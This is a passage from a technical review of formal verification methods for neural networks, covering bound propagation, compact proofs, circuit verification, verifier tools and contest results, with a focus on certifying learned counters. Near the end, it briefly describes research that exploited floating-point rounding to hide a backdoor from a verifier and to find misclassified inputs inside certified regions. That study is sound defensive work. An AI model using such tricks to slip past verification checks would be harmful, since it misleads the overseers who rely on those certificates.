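CROWN does worse than intervals here for the reason the small case showed. It bounds each of the 64 products in a score separately, while the interval method first combines the query and key matrices, which keeps the cancellation between them. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the certified share nearly matches the share that withstood attack, so the bounds lose little precision. The gap is much wider in later layers. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, bounding only as far as the second of 24 layers took about 45 minutes per sample.

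### Whether these certificates are sound

The remainder has to cover the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere in the neighbourhood. Calculating this exactly for several transformer layers is too hard, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it by measuring how much the Jacobian changes at 30 sampled points and multiplying the largest change by a safety factor. The true maximum may lie between the samples, and then the certificate could be false. Results beyond the first layer are therefore not guaranteed to be true, although Zhang and colleagues call them sound.

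To certify the word that GPT-2 small predicts next, they also estimate from samples how far the final activations can move. Earlier drafts multiplied this estimate by 1.5, and in two cases an attack changed a prediction that the method had certified. They then raised the factor to 2 and found no counterexample in 450 tests on BERT-tiny and GPT-2. This is useful evidence, but they chose the factor after seeing attacks succeed, and attacks, like samples, can miss harmful inputs. The certificate also has no stated probability of error, which a statistical guarantee would have.

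The largest factor by which each layer can magnify a change gives a rigorous bound on the remainder. On a four-layer test model, this bound was at least 75 times as large as the padded estimate, so proofs that used it would probably rarely succeed.

Two of the comparisons raise a further doubt, because a sound method can't certify more cases than withstand attack. In the last layer of the four-layer model, Zhang and colleagues certified the most-attended token in 85 per cent of cases, but only 80 per cent withstood attack. For evidence mass in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the figures are 95.4 and 89.0 per cent. Unless the paired figures cover different cases, some of these certificates must be false. The sampled remainder can't explain the second discrepancy, since the first-layer calculation doesn't use it. The first-layer results for the most-attended token don't have this conflict and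 come from a direct calculation, so the finding about heads 0.1 and 0.10 is more reliable.

### How close existing proofs come to a count

None of the work reviewed here proves a bound on a count inside a transformer. The verifiers built on linear bounds certify a classifier's final answer, and the verification competition's vision transformer benchmark also concerns the final answer. Zhang and colleagues mostly certify attention weights. Ataei comes closest by bounding a single head's output along any chosen direction, which could be the direction of a linear probe for the count.

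How hard this is depends on the input set. If the current token and one other token can vary continuously within boxes, finding the exact maximum is already NP-hard, because the query and the key then vary together. If each position instead has a list of possible tokens, Ataei's method finds the exact maximum quickly. Let *h*ⱼ be the amount that token *j*'s value contributes along the chosen direction. The head's output in that direction exceeds a number *λ* exactly when

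exp(*s*₁)(*h*₁ − *λ*) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)(*h*ₙ − *λ*) > 0

The search then works as follows:

1. Fix the current token, and with it the query. Each term in the sum now depends on only one token.
2. At every other position, choose the listed token that makes its term largest. If the sum is positive, some string exceeds *λ*.
3. Raise or lower *λ* until the sum is zero. That value is the maximum for this query.
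4. Repeat for every possible current token and take the highest result.

This suits a bracket counter well. For strings of 20 symbols with three choices at each position, each value of *λ* requires fewer than 200 terms, although there are about 3.5 billion strings. In the first layer of a model like GPT-2, each token's normalized vector depends only on the token and its position, so the engineer can compute it in advance and normalization adds no difficulty.

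The search could probably also include a simple reference count. For each *n*, the engineer would consider only strings with exactly *n* opening brackets. They would calculate how much an opening bracket raises the sum at each position compared with the best other symbol, and place the brackets where they raise it most. Doing this for both the maximum and the minimum at every *n* would give an exact error bound for one head that counts opening brackets. None of the work reviewed here includes this calculation.

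The method applies only to the first layer, since later layers receive vectors that already mix information from many tokens. Several heads may also produce a count together, as they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding the heads' separate maxima gives a valid bound, but a loose one if different strings produce those maxima.

For continuous inputs, Ataei gives an approximate bound that tracks how scores and values vary together. On GPT-2 small it was tighter than CROWN for every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. When the normalized tokens could change by 0.1 per cent of their length, the bound exceeded the true maximum by at most 1 per cent of the output's range in 54 per cent of cases. With changes of 1 per cent, the median excess was 13.5 per cent. One calculation typically took more than six minutes for a head attending to 13 tokens, which is fewer than the 20 or so in a line of 80 characters.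 Faster computers would shorten the calculation, but Ataei also proves that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always get within 0.5 per cent of the output's range once a score can vary by a little more than 1.

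## Using the explanation to shorten the proof

Knowing how a mechanism works can greatly reduce the computation needed to prove something about it, as the one-line error bound for the leaking counter showed. No explanation fits a trained network as exactly as the formula fits that counter, so a proof that uses an explanation must also bound the difference between the explanation and the weights.

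### Finding the largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on transformers with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward blocks. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The team trained 151 models from different random starting points, and on average they answered 99.92 per cent of all sequences correctly. A brute-force proof of a model's accuracy runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. The result is exact, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

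The head gives larger numbers more attention and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so in a sequence with one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets about 53 per cent of the attention. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

The first shortcut relies on the head's output being a weighted average. Gross and colleagues prove that a model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number from the sequence. For 17, 40, 5, 23, the simpler sequences combine 40 and 23 with 17 or with 5. The proof checks combinations of three numbers instead of four, assumes the least favourable order for each, and calculates the products of the weight matrices only once.

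A second shortcut uses the fact that the head pays more attention to larger numbers. If the largest number exceeds another by enough, the smaller one gets so little attention that the proof can assume the worst about what the head copies from it. The proof then only has to check pairs.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
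| Pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without separating out averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first shortcut cuts the computation by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The second cuts the computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the proved accuracy by 25 points.

The bound in the last row is weaker because the proof treats linked terms as independent, which also makes interval bounds loose. When two terms of a sum depend on the same number *y*, a proof that minimizes each term separately can use a different *y* in each. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average effect of *y* from one term into the other. This requires knowing which variable each term mainly depends on.

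These proofs bound the share of correct answers, whereas a range certificate has to hold for every input in its set. But the proofs handle each group of sequences separately, so an engineer could use the groups where the proof succeeds as the input set for a certificate.

### Unexplained errors that add up

The matrix that determines the attention scores has one component about 620 times as large as the next, so a proof can replace the matrix with that component and bound the small remainder. The matrix is a product of the embedding, query and key matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately and assumed the remainders combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

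Depth makes this problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a general recipe for such proofs, so that nobody has to write a new one by hand for each model. It starts from a crosscoder, a separately trained model that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features, and bounds the error of that description layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ *K* × (error before it) + (new error in this layer)

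Here *K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. With *K* = 2 and a new error of 0.01 in every layer, the bound after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10. The bounds were informative for single feed-forward layers but too loose to prove anything for the full models tested.

Part of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average 30 per cent of the total input from features to a neuron. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80 per cent but increased the reconstruction error by about 20 per cent. The penalty brings the explanation closer to one that a proof could use, but the magnification from layer to layer remains.

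### Modular addition and permutations

Modular addition is closer to counting than finding a maximum is. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers *a* and *b* modulo 59. Earlier research had found that such a network represents numbers as angles, and that its feed-forward layer turns the angle *k*(*a* + *b*)/2 into *k*(*a* + *b*) for a few values of *k*. How the layer doubles the angle was unclear. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like a narrow rectangle under a curve, so that adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

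∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] cos(*kc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with *φ* from −π to π

The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct sum, so it can serve as a score for each candidate answer.

The explanation also gives an error bound. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the gap between the curve and a rectangle is at most twice the horizontal distance from the neuron's position. Adding up these gaps over all the neurons bounds the error for every *a*, *b* and *c* at once, without running the layer on the 3,481 possible pairs. For the non-linear part of the layer, the proved bound on the relative error is 0.48 to 0.70, depending on *k*, while the actual error is 0.03 to 0.05. A bound below 1 is informative, but this one is more than ten times the actual error. Overlaps and gaps between neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues could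 not find a quick way to account for that.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained much tighter results for small networks that combine two permutations of five objects. Their verifier works in three steps:

1. It uses the explanation to construct an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the correct answer wins in the idealized network. Because of the network's symmetry, one input is enough for this.
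3. It bounds the difference between the idealized and the real network. Wherever the margin exceeds this difference, the real network must also be right.

This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on all 14,400 pairs. It proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, and nothing for about half.

The third step ties the explanation to the original weights. If the explanation is wrong, the difference exceeds the margin and the proved accuracy falls, but the verifier never certifies more accuracy than the network has. Many of the networks for which it proved nothing did work differently from the explanation. An older explanation of the same task gave a bound of zero for every network. Researchers had supported that explanation with causal interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that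 it cannot describe, the results again appeared to support it. This is a good reason not to rely on interventions alone to confirm a counter. A bound of zero is weaker evidence against an explanation, because the bound may just be loose.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science, and judge compact proofs promising because such proofs meet many of the criteria. Jaburi also worked on the permutation proofs, so this assessment isn't entirely independent.

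### Circuits that provably match the network

Another approach keeps the original weights but only some of the components, called a circuit. Researchers usually test a circuit by setting every other component to zero or to its average (patching) and comparing the outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that the outputs match throughout a continuous region.

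They give the verification tool a combined network that contains the full network and a copy of the circuit, both receiving the same input. In the copy, every component outside the circuit has a fixed value. The tool then has to prove

|circuit's output − network's output| ≤ *δ*, for every input in the region

Fixed values are somewhat arbitrary, since the network may never produce them. Hadad and colleagues therefore also prove robustness to patched values. Each component outside the circuit is set to the value it has when the full network receives a separate input *z*. The circuit's output on a reference input *x* must then stay within *δ* of the full network's output on *x* for every *z* in its region.

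They tested both properties on small image classifiers using α,β-CROWN. The components are neurons for the first dataset below and filters for the others. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. The second and third columns describe circuits that matched the network on sampled inputs.

| Images | Sampled circuits that match over the whole region | Components (sampled / certified) | Time to certify: inputs | Time to certify: patched values |
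|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 612 s | 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 2,971 s | 5,409 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 991 s | 2,907 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 180 s | 176 s |

More than half of the sampled circuits fail somewhere in the region, even though they matched the network on every sample. Certified circuits have only about one to three more components. But finding one takes minutes or hours instead of less than a second, because the search needs a new proof for each component it tries to remove.

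Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. Their toy example has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. Its output is the exclusive or (XOR) of six components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The components are A = *x*₂, B = C = *x*₁, D = E = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and F = 0, so the output is always *x*₂.

| Kind of minimality | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
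| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the match | A, B, C, D, E |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer components | A |

Removing one component at a time can stop at a circuit of components A, B and C even when A alone would match. But if adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match, this search always finds a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds if the circuit is robust both to changed inputs and to patched values, the patched values come from a region at least as large as the input region, and the values of different components can be combined freely. To find the smallest circuit of all, they look for small groups of components such that every matching circuit needs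 at least one member of each group. A solver then finds the smallest selection that includes a member of every group.

An engineer could apply the method to a count by comparing readings instead of final outputs. Suppose one proof shows that the circuit's reading stays between 0 and 80, and another shows that the full network's reading stays within 0.3 of the circuit's. The full network's reading then stays between −0.3 and 80.3, inside the safe range of −0.5 to 80.5. This saves work only if the engineer proves the match once and then checks several properties on the circuit alone, because the query for the match contains the whole network as well as the circuit.

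Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a similar paired query for language models. They bound the difference between a layer's activations and their reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained model that breaks activations down into readable features. In GPT-2 the difference grows in later layers, and attacks confirm that loose bounds aren't the only cause. Including the bounds in the autoencoder's training reduced the proved difference at layer 6 by about 90 per cent, but they could still prove only two or three of the 20 strongest features to stay active when synonyms replace words in a sentence. The autoencoder may not be the cause, since replacing a single word changes GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21 per cent of cases.

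Each of these proofs covers one layer and a set of activations built from samples. To join them into a proof for the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that every possible output of one block falls within the set assumed for the next. At layer 6, the set they could verify was about five times too small to meet this requirement.

### Programs and automata in place of the network

Checking a short program is much easier than checking a network. C-RASP is a small programming language designed to express what transformers can compute, and its main operation counts earlier positions that meet a condition. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, give a bracket checker as an example. In plain notation it reads

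```
Open     := number of "(" so far
Close    := number of ")" so far
Bad      := Open < Close
Balanced := (number of Bad positions so far = 0) and (Open = Close)
```

They translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, where each count becomes a variable that increases by 0 or 1 at each step. An existing checker, Kind2, can then try to prove a property for inputs of every length, for example that two programs accept the same strings. The problem is undecidable in general, so the checker may not finish, but learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in each of their tests.

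These programs are not connected to a trained transformer's weights. Jiang and colleagues learn each program from examples of strings it should accept or reject, by making random changes and mostly keeping those that help. The program's counts are exact whole numbers of any size, so they cannot saturate, drift or stall. A proof about the program therefore does not rule out any of these failures in a network. The program could still serve as a precise definition of the reference count, but someone would have to prove that the network's reading stays close to that count.

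Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, do start from the network. They construct a weighted automaton, which has a fixed number of states and assigns a number to every string, such as its probability. They first rewrite a single attention layer as a recurrent calculation that keeps a running total of the exponentials and a running average of the values. They then join every pair of strings up to a chosen length, evaluate the calculation on each joined string, and construct the automaton from the table of results. With three symbols and a maximum length of 10, there are 88,573 strings, so the table has about 7.8 billion entries, one for each pair. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion strings of length two alone.

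The automaton only approximates the model, and a statistical test uses samples to check, at a stated confidence level, whether the two assign similar probabilities to strings overall. Even if the absolute differences in probability add up to no more than 0.01, the total probability of some set of strings can be as much as 0.005 higher under the model than under the automaton. The strings that make a counter fail could easily have a total probability below 0.005, so the automaton might miss them completely.

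Recurrent counters seem better suited to extraction because they update a state one symbol at a time. Gross and colleagues mention work by Michaud and colleagues that automatically produces programs from recurrent networks with two-dimensional states. For a bracket counter, the program would keep a single whole number and raise or lower it by 1. A proof that the reading always rounds to that number would link the program to the weights. The error bound for the leaking counter proves this, but only for a limited number of steps.

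### Universal claims and typical inputs

The case for combining interpretability with formal methods is that safety requires universal claims, such as "this counter never leaves its safe range on these inputs." Samples can refute such a claim but cannot establish it unless they include every input, as the sampled circuits in the image classifiers showed. Palumbo and colleagues test their axioms on samples, so their tests have the same limit.

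The main objection is that a proof has to assume the worst case even when it almost never happens. Suppose a counter makes an error of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps. If all the errors have the same sign, they add up to 1, enough to make the count wrong. If their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.03. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with heuristic estimates for typical cases. Here the estimate would be about 0.03, unless there was evidence that the errors were related.

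There often is such evidence for learned counters. Most of the LSTMs that El-Naggar and colleagues tested erred in the same direction, and the leak in the example always pulls the count towards zero. A heuristic estimate would have to include this shared bias. Errors that are independent on ordinary text can also go in the same direction on an unusual string.

Research on such estimates is at an early stage. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, calculates the average loss of wide feed-forward networks from their weights, without running them on samples, and needs less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. These networks have random weights, so they have not learned any mechanism. Neyman and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that estimates based on a network's structure can match or beat any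 other method. If the advantage over sampling extends to trained networks, such estimates could be especially useful for rare failures, which sampling would need millions of inputs to find.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, keep sampling but guarantee its error rate. In each trial, they replace the activations of a few components with those from another input and check whether the output changes accordingly. Their test then certifies a claim, such as a success rate above 90 per cent, with a probability of at most *α* of certifying a false one. The average number of trials is at least

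log(1/*α*) / *D*

where *D* measures how much information each trial gives for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. For *α* = 0.05, a component set with a true success rate of 95 per cent needs at least about 180 trials, and one with a rate of 91 per cent needs at least about 5,200. In the tests on circuits, the actual number was 3.5 to 19 times this minimum.

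The method works on much larger models than the proofs do. He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They also found that equally accurate models can differ internally. Thirty recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones were all 100 per cent accurate, but the number of hidden units needed to carry that information ranged from two to four.

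The same test could establish that substituting a count moves the line break correctly on more than 90 per cent of a chosen set of prompts. That would greatly strengthen the evidence from the single "aluminum" prompt. But the guarantee covers only the distribution the prompts come from. If one prompt in a thousand is a git diff, the claim can be true even if the substitution fails on every git diff.

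## Choosing a tool and judging its answer

Most of these methods exist as working software, so an engineer with a query about a counter rarely has to write a verifier. The choice of tool depends on the network and the form of the query. The engineer also has to judge how far to trust the answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a tool answers "proved", it usually doesn't supply a proof that can be checked.

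### Seven tools compared

Six of the tools below entered the annual verification contest in both 2025 and 2026, and their descriptions here mostly follow what their developers wrote in the contest reports. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not enter in either year.

| Tool | Method | Layers and functions | Recurrent / transformer | Inner activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | Most common layers; ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, sine | Yes / yes | Bounds any node |
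| NeuralSAT | Clause learning with fast bounds | Those in all regular contest benchmarks | Not listed / small ones | Cut the network |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | Fully connected, convolutional; ReLU, sigmoid, softmax | Yes / yes | Layer by layer |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting of inputs and neurons | Fully connected, convolutional; ReLU, tanh, sigmoid | Control loops / not listed | Layer by layer |
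| NNV | Star sets, exact or approximate | Fully connected, convolutional, graph networks | Yes / not listed | Layer by layer |
| nnenum | Star sets and zonotopes | ReLU with linear layers | Unrolled ReLU only / no | Layer by layer |
| Marabou | SMT with numerical optimization | ReLU and similar, some smooth functions | Through RnnVerify / limited | Any neuron in the query |

According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, Marabou's search relaxes the ReLUs, adds up how far each one is from its correct output, and tries to reduce that sum to zero. All seven tools can bound a count if the engineer cuts the network where the count is stored. α,β-CROWN can also bound it without cutting the network, because its underlying library, auto_LiRPA, computes bounds for any intermediate node.

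The next table covers practical matters and contest results. Gurobi is a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. The last two columns refer to the 3,373 problems in the regular track of the 2026 contest.

| Tool | Hardware | Licence | Place 2025 / 2026 | Solved | Counted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU or CPU | Public code; Gurobi for some problems | 1 / 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
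| NeuralSAT | GPU | Public code; Gurobi | 2 / 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| PyRAT | GPU or CPU | Closed; free for academic research | 3 / 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
| CORA | GPU | Public code; MATLAB | 4 / 6 | 1,776 | 1 |
| NNV | Mostly CPU | Public code; MATLAB | 5 / 5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| nnenum | CPU | Public code; Gurobi optional | 6 / 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| Marabou | CPU | Public code | Did not enter | – | – |

### The 2025 and 2026 contests

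The 2025 round had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and seven tools completed it. A benchmark belongs to the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

The organizers presented the next results in Lisbon on 24 July 2026, covering 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 points in the regular track and all 600 in the extended one. Ladner and colleagues report that a newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 2,278.6 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines several familiar methods with a fast solver for splitting on GPUs, and the organizers counted none of its answers in the regular track as wrong.

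Another entry, SuperSimple, uses only basic methods. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if neither produces a proof. It solved 46 per cent of the regular problems, whereas α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent. An engineer can therefore reasonably start with plain bounds and turn to branch and bound only if those fail. The leading scores are also partly due to tuning, since participants choose their tools' settings and many adapt them to each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning, which matters to someone with a new kind of query and no expert to ask.

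Three benchmarks resemble the queries needed to verify a learned counter, although no benchmark in either round contains one. The cersyve benchmark partly tests whether tools can check that every permitted state of a control system leads to another permitted state, as an inductive invariant requires. In LinearizeNN, tools check whether an output stays close to a linear function of the input, as an error bound requires. SAT ReLU has up to 100 inputs that must each be 0 or 1, like the numbers that select a bracket. Because a range certificate needs a proof, the table counts only the true properties that each tool proved in 2026.

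| Tool | Permitted states (6 true) | Close to a linear function (59 true) | Inputs of 0 or 1 (50 true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 59 | 50 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 59 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 5 | 59 | 39 |
| CORA | 5 | 59 | 50 |
| NNV | 1 | 59 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 59 | 3 |

The results in the middle column are encouraging for error bounds, although those networks have only four inputs. For the inductive step of a small ReLU counter, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT look like the best choices, and Marabou is worth trying because RnnVerify already sends it queries of this kind. An LSTM uses tanh, sigmoid and products of the two, so α,β-CROWN or PyRAT seems suitable. For a count in a transformer, the natural candidates are α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, since all three have proved properties of small vision transformers.

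Some properties compare two runs of the network, such as whether one extra opening bracket always raises the reading by about 1. Four of the extended benchmarks in 2026 came only in VNN-LIB 2.0, the version of the query language that can express such comparisons. α,β-CROWN earned the top score on all four. PyRAT, whose developers added support for relations between inputs and between networks, came third in the extended track.

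Running a second tool is often worthwhile because the overall ranking doesn't show how widely a tool's results can vary between benchmarks. nnenum came eleventh overall but solved every problem in a benchmark on predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts. PyRAT came third but solved only one of 45 traffic-sign problems, while α,β-CROWN solved 36.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

A small network can be harder for a tool to verify than a much larger one. The largest network in the contest is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. One of the smallest has 275 and concerns the stability of a simulated drone. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for both networks, and PyRAT did much better on VGG16. The table shows results from 2026, except for the vision transformers, whose results are from 2025.

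| Networks | Parameters | What can vary | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 input values | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | Two inputs | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | All 3,072 input values, by 1/255 | 125 of 200 | 83 of 200 |
| Drone stability | 275 | Six inputs | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

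Changing one pixel of a photograph barely affects most of the neurons in VGG16, so nearly all the ReLU inputs keep the same sign over the whole input set and the network is close to linear there. The number of parameters mostly affects how long each pass takes. The transformers have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and are simplified by using batch normalization in place of layer normalization. At inference, batch normalization multiplies and shifts by fixed amounts, which avoids the division that makes layer normalization hard to bound. The tools still have to bound softmax and the products of queries and keys while every pixel varies.

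The sets of problems also differ in how their creators selected them. The transformer set excludes images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample, so 62.5 per cent is a success rate on the harder cases. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 189 of the 272 problems in the transformer set and an object-detection benchmark combined. At least 117 of those must be from the transformer set, because the object-detection benchmark has only 72 problems.

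Tools have verified a network with 138 million parameters, but the inputs were versions of a photograph with a few altered pixels. This doesn't show that they can bound a count in a language model of similar size, such as GPT-2 small, because that proof would have to cover every string up to some length. A bracket counter is more like the drone problem, where the network is tiny but a proof has to cover a wide region of states, and tools of similar overall strength can differ by a factor of ten.

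### Memory and multiple GPUs

Linear bound propagation runs fastest on a GPU, but its data must normally fit in that GPU's memory. This data includes the network's weights, the coefficient matrices that link each bound to the input, and the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN uses for ReLUs. In 2026, the larger of the two GPUs available to contestants had 24 gigabytes of memory. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two methods, both borrowed from large-model training, for dividing the data between two GPUs.

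The first, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices. On a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. Its bounds are less precise in deeper networks because it falls back on intervals for some inner layers. These are the bounds that moved by up to 792.

The second, called fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights among the GPUs. Before computing each layer, the GPUs exchange their parts so that each briefly holds that layer's full weight matrix, and they discard it afterwards. The arithmetic is unchanged, and in every test the bounds matched those from one GPU bit for bit. For wide networks with 4 to 8 layers, peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent.

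But these savings apply to a single pass of CROWN, and they disappeared when Vorobyov and Ilyushin added branch and bound. Their test network for handwritten digits had 1.5 megabytes of weights and about 1.5 gigabytes of slopes. Dividing the weights between two GPUs raised peak memory per GPU from 1,537 megabytes to 1,541. Dividing them also slightly raised memory per GPU on a larger image classifier, which had about 95 megabytes of weights and more than 4 gigabytes of slopes.

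The slopes use so much memory because the tool adjusts them separately for each case and each quantity it bounds. When the tool processed 512 cases at once instead of 4,096, peak memory on the digit network fell from 1,537 to 212 megabytes. An engineer who runs out of memory can therefore process fewer cases at a time, which is slower but doesn't require a second GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the next step is to divide the slopes between GPUs.

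An unrolled counter is likely to reach this limit early. Each copy of the step reuses the same weights but adds new neurons, and therefore new slopes. If a recurrent network has 32 ReLUs and the tool uses a separate slope on every earlier ReLU whenever it bounds the input of a later one, 20 steps require about 195,000 slopes. 200 steps require about 20 million, which take up 80 megabytes for each case in single precision. This is another reason to prefer an inductive invariant, which needs only one copy of the step.

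### Networks that run in a loop

A separate competition covers networks that repeatedly act on their surroundings. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe its eighth round, in which four tools were applied to 12 control problems. In each problem, a network reads the state of a physical system and chooses an action, the system changes according to its equations, and the cycle repeats. The tool has to enclose every state the system can reach. The organizers deliberately don't rank the tools.

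All four tools combine a method for the network with one for the equations of motion:

- **CORA** uses polynomial zonotopes. It first simulates random runs, and if one breaks the rule, it confirms the violation with a rigorous calculation.
- **CROWN-Reach** joins linear bounds from CROWN to Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval for the error. It can also split the set of starting states.
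- **JuliaReach** uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the motion.
- **immrax** uses intervals or polytopes with CROWN. It treats the network as acting continuously, although most of the controllers act at fixed intervals.

The networks are small and the starting sets are narrow. One controller, with five layers of 20 neurons, keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front. The lead car starts at a speed between 32 and 32.2 and brakes suddenly. The tool must prove that the cars stay a safe distance apart for the next 5 seconds, during which the controller acts 50 times. In another problem, an aircraft system gives the pilot one of nine instructions each second, and the previous instruction determines which of nine networks chooses the next one. This loop has an explicit memory with nine possible values, which is closer to a learned state variable.

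An engineer could model a recurrent counter this way, treating the cell state as the physical state and each new symbol as an unknown disturbance. The tools would then carry the bounds from step to step without unrolling the network. immrax would fit poorly because a counter changes only when a symbol arrives. I doubt the other tools would do as well on counters as on vehicles. A good controller shrinks earlier errors by steering the system back towards its target, while a counter has to preserve its value, including any error. Runs of 20 to 50 steps are also far shorter than the hundreds of symbols after which trained LSTMs begin to miscount.

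### Rounding inside the verifier

The proofs that these methods are sound assume exact arithmetic, but the tools calculate with rounded numbers. The difference is usually tiny, but it can make a proven bound false. Suppose a network adds 33,554,432 (2²⁵) to an input *x* between 0 and 1 and subtracts the same number in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the result is *x*, which can be as high as 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, representable numbers just above 33,554,432 are 4 apart, so the sum rounds back to 33,554,432 and the result is always 0. A verifier that calculates interval bounds in 32 bits therefore obtains [0, 0] and concludes that the result never exceeds 0.5, which is false if the deployed network runs in 64 bits.

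A verifier can prevent this by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. The upper limit of the sum then becomes 33,554,436, and the final interval is [0, 4], which is loose but sound. PyRAT's developers state that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. They chose a machine with a GPU for the 2026 contest, so the guarantee may not cover all of its contest results. An engineer who wants the guarantee can run PyRAT on a CPU, but it will take longer.

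Researchers have exploited rounding errors to fool verifiers. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used very large weights to hide a backdoor from MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. MIPVerify certified the network as robust, although a particular input pattern changed the network's answers. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that ordinary trained networks are vulnerable too. They started from images that were only just certifiable and found misclassified inputs inside the certified regions.

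Attackers are unlikely to plant a backdoor in a bracket counter, and trained weights rarely differ in size as much as in the first attack. Jia and Rinard's result is more relevant to counters because it concerns properties that hold by a very small margin. At depth 1, the leaking counter handles every string correctly by a margin of 0.000025, which ordinary rounding error could exceed over many steps.

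### Different arithmetic in the deployed model

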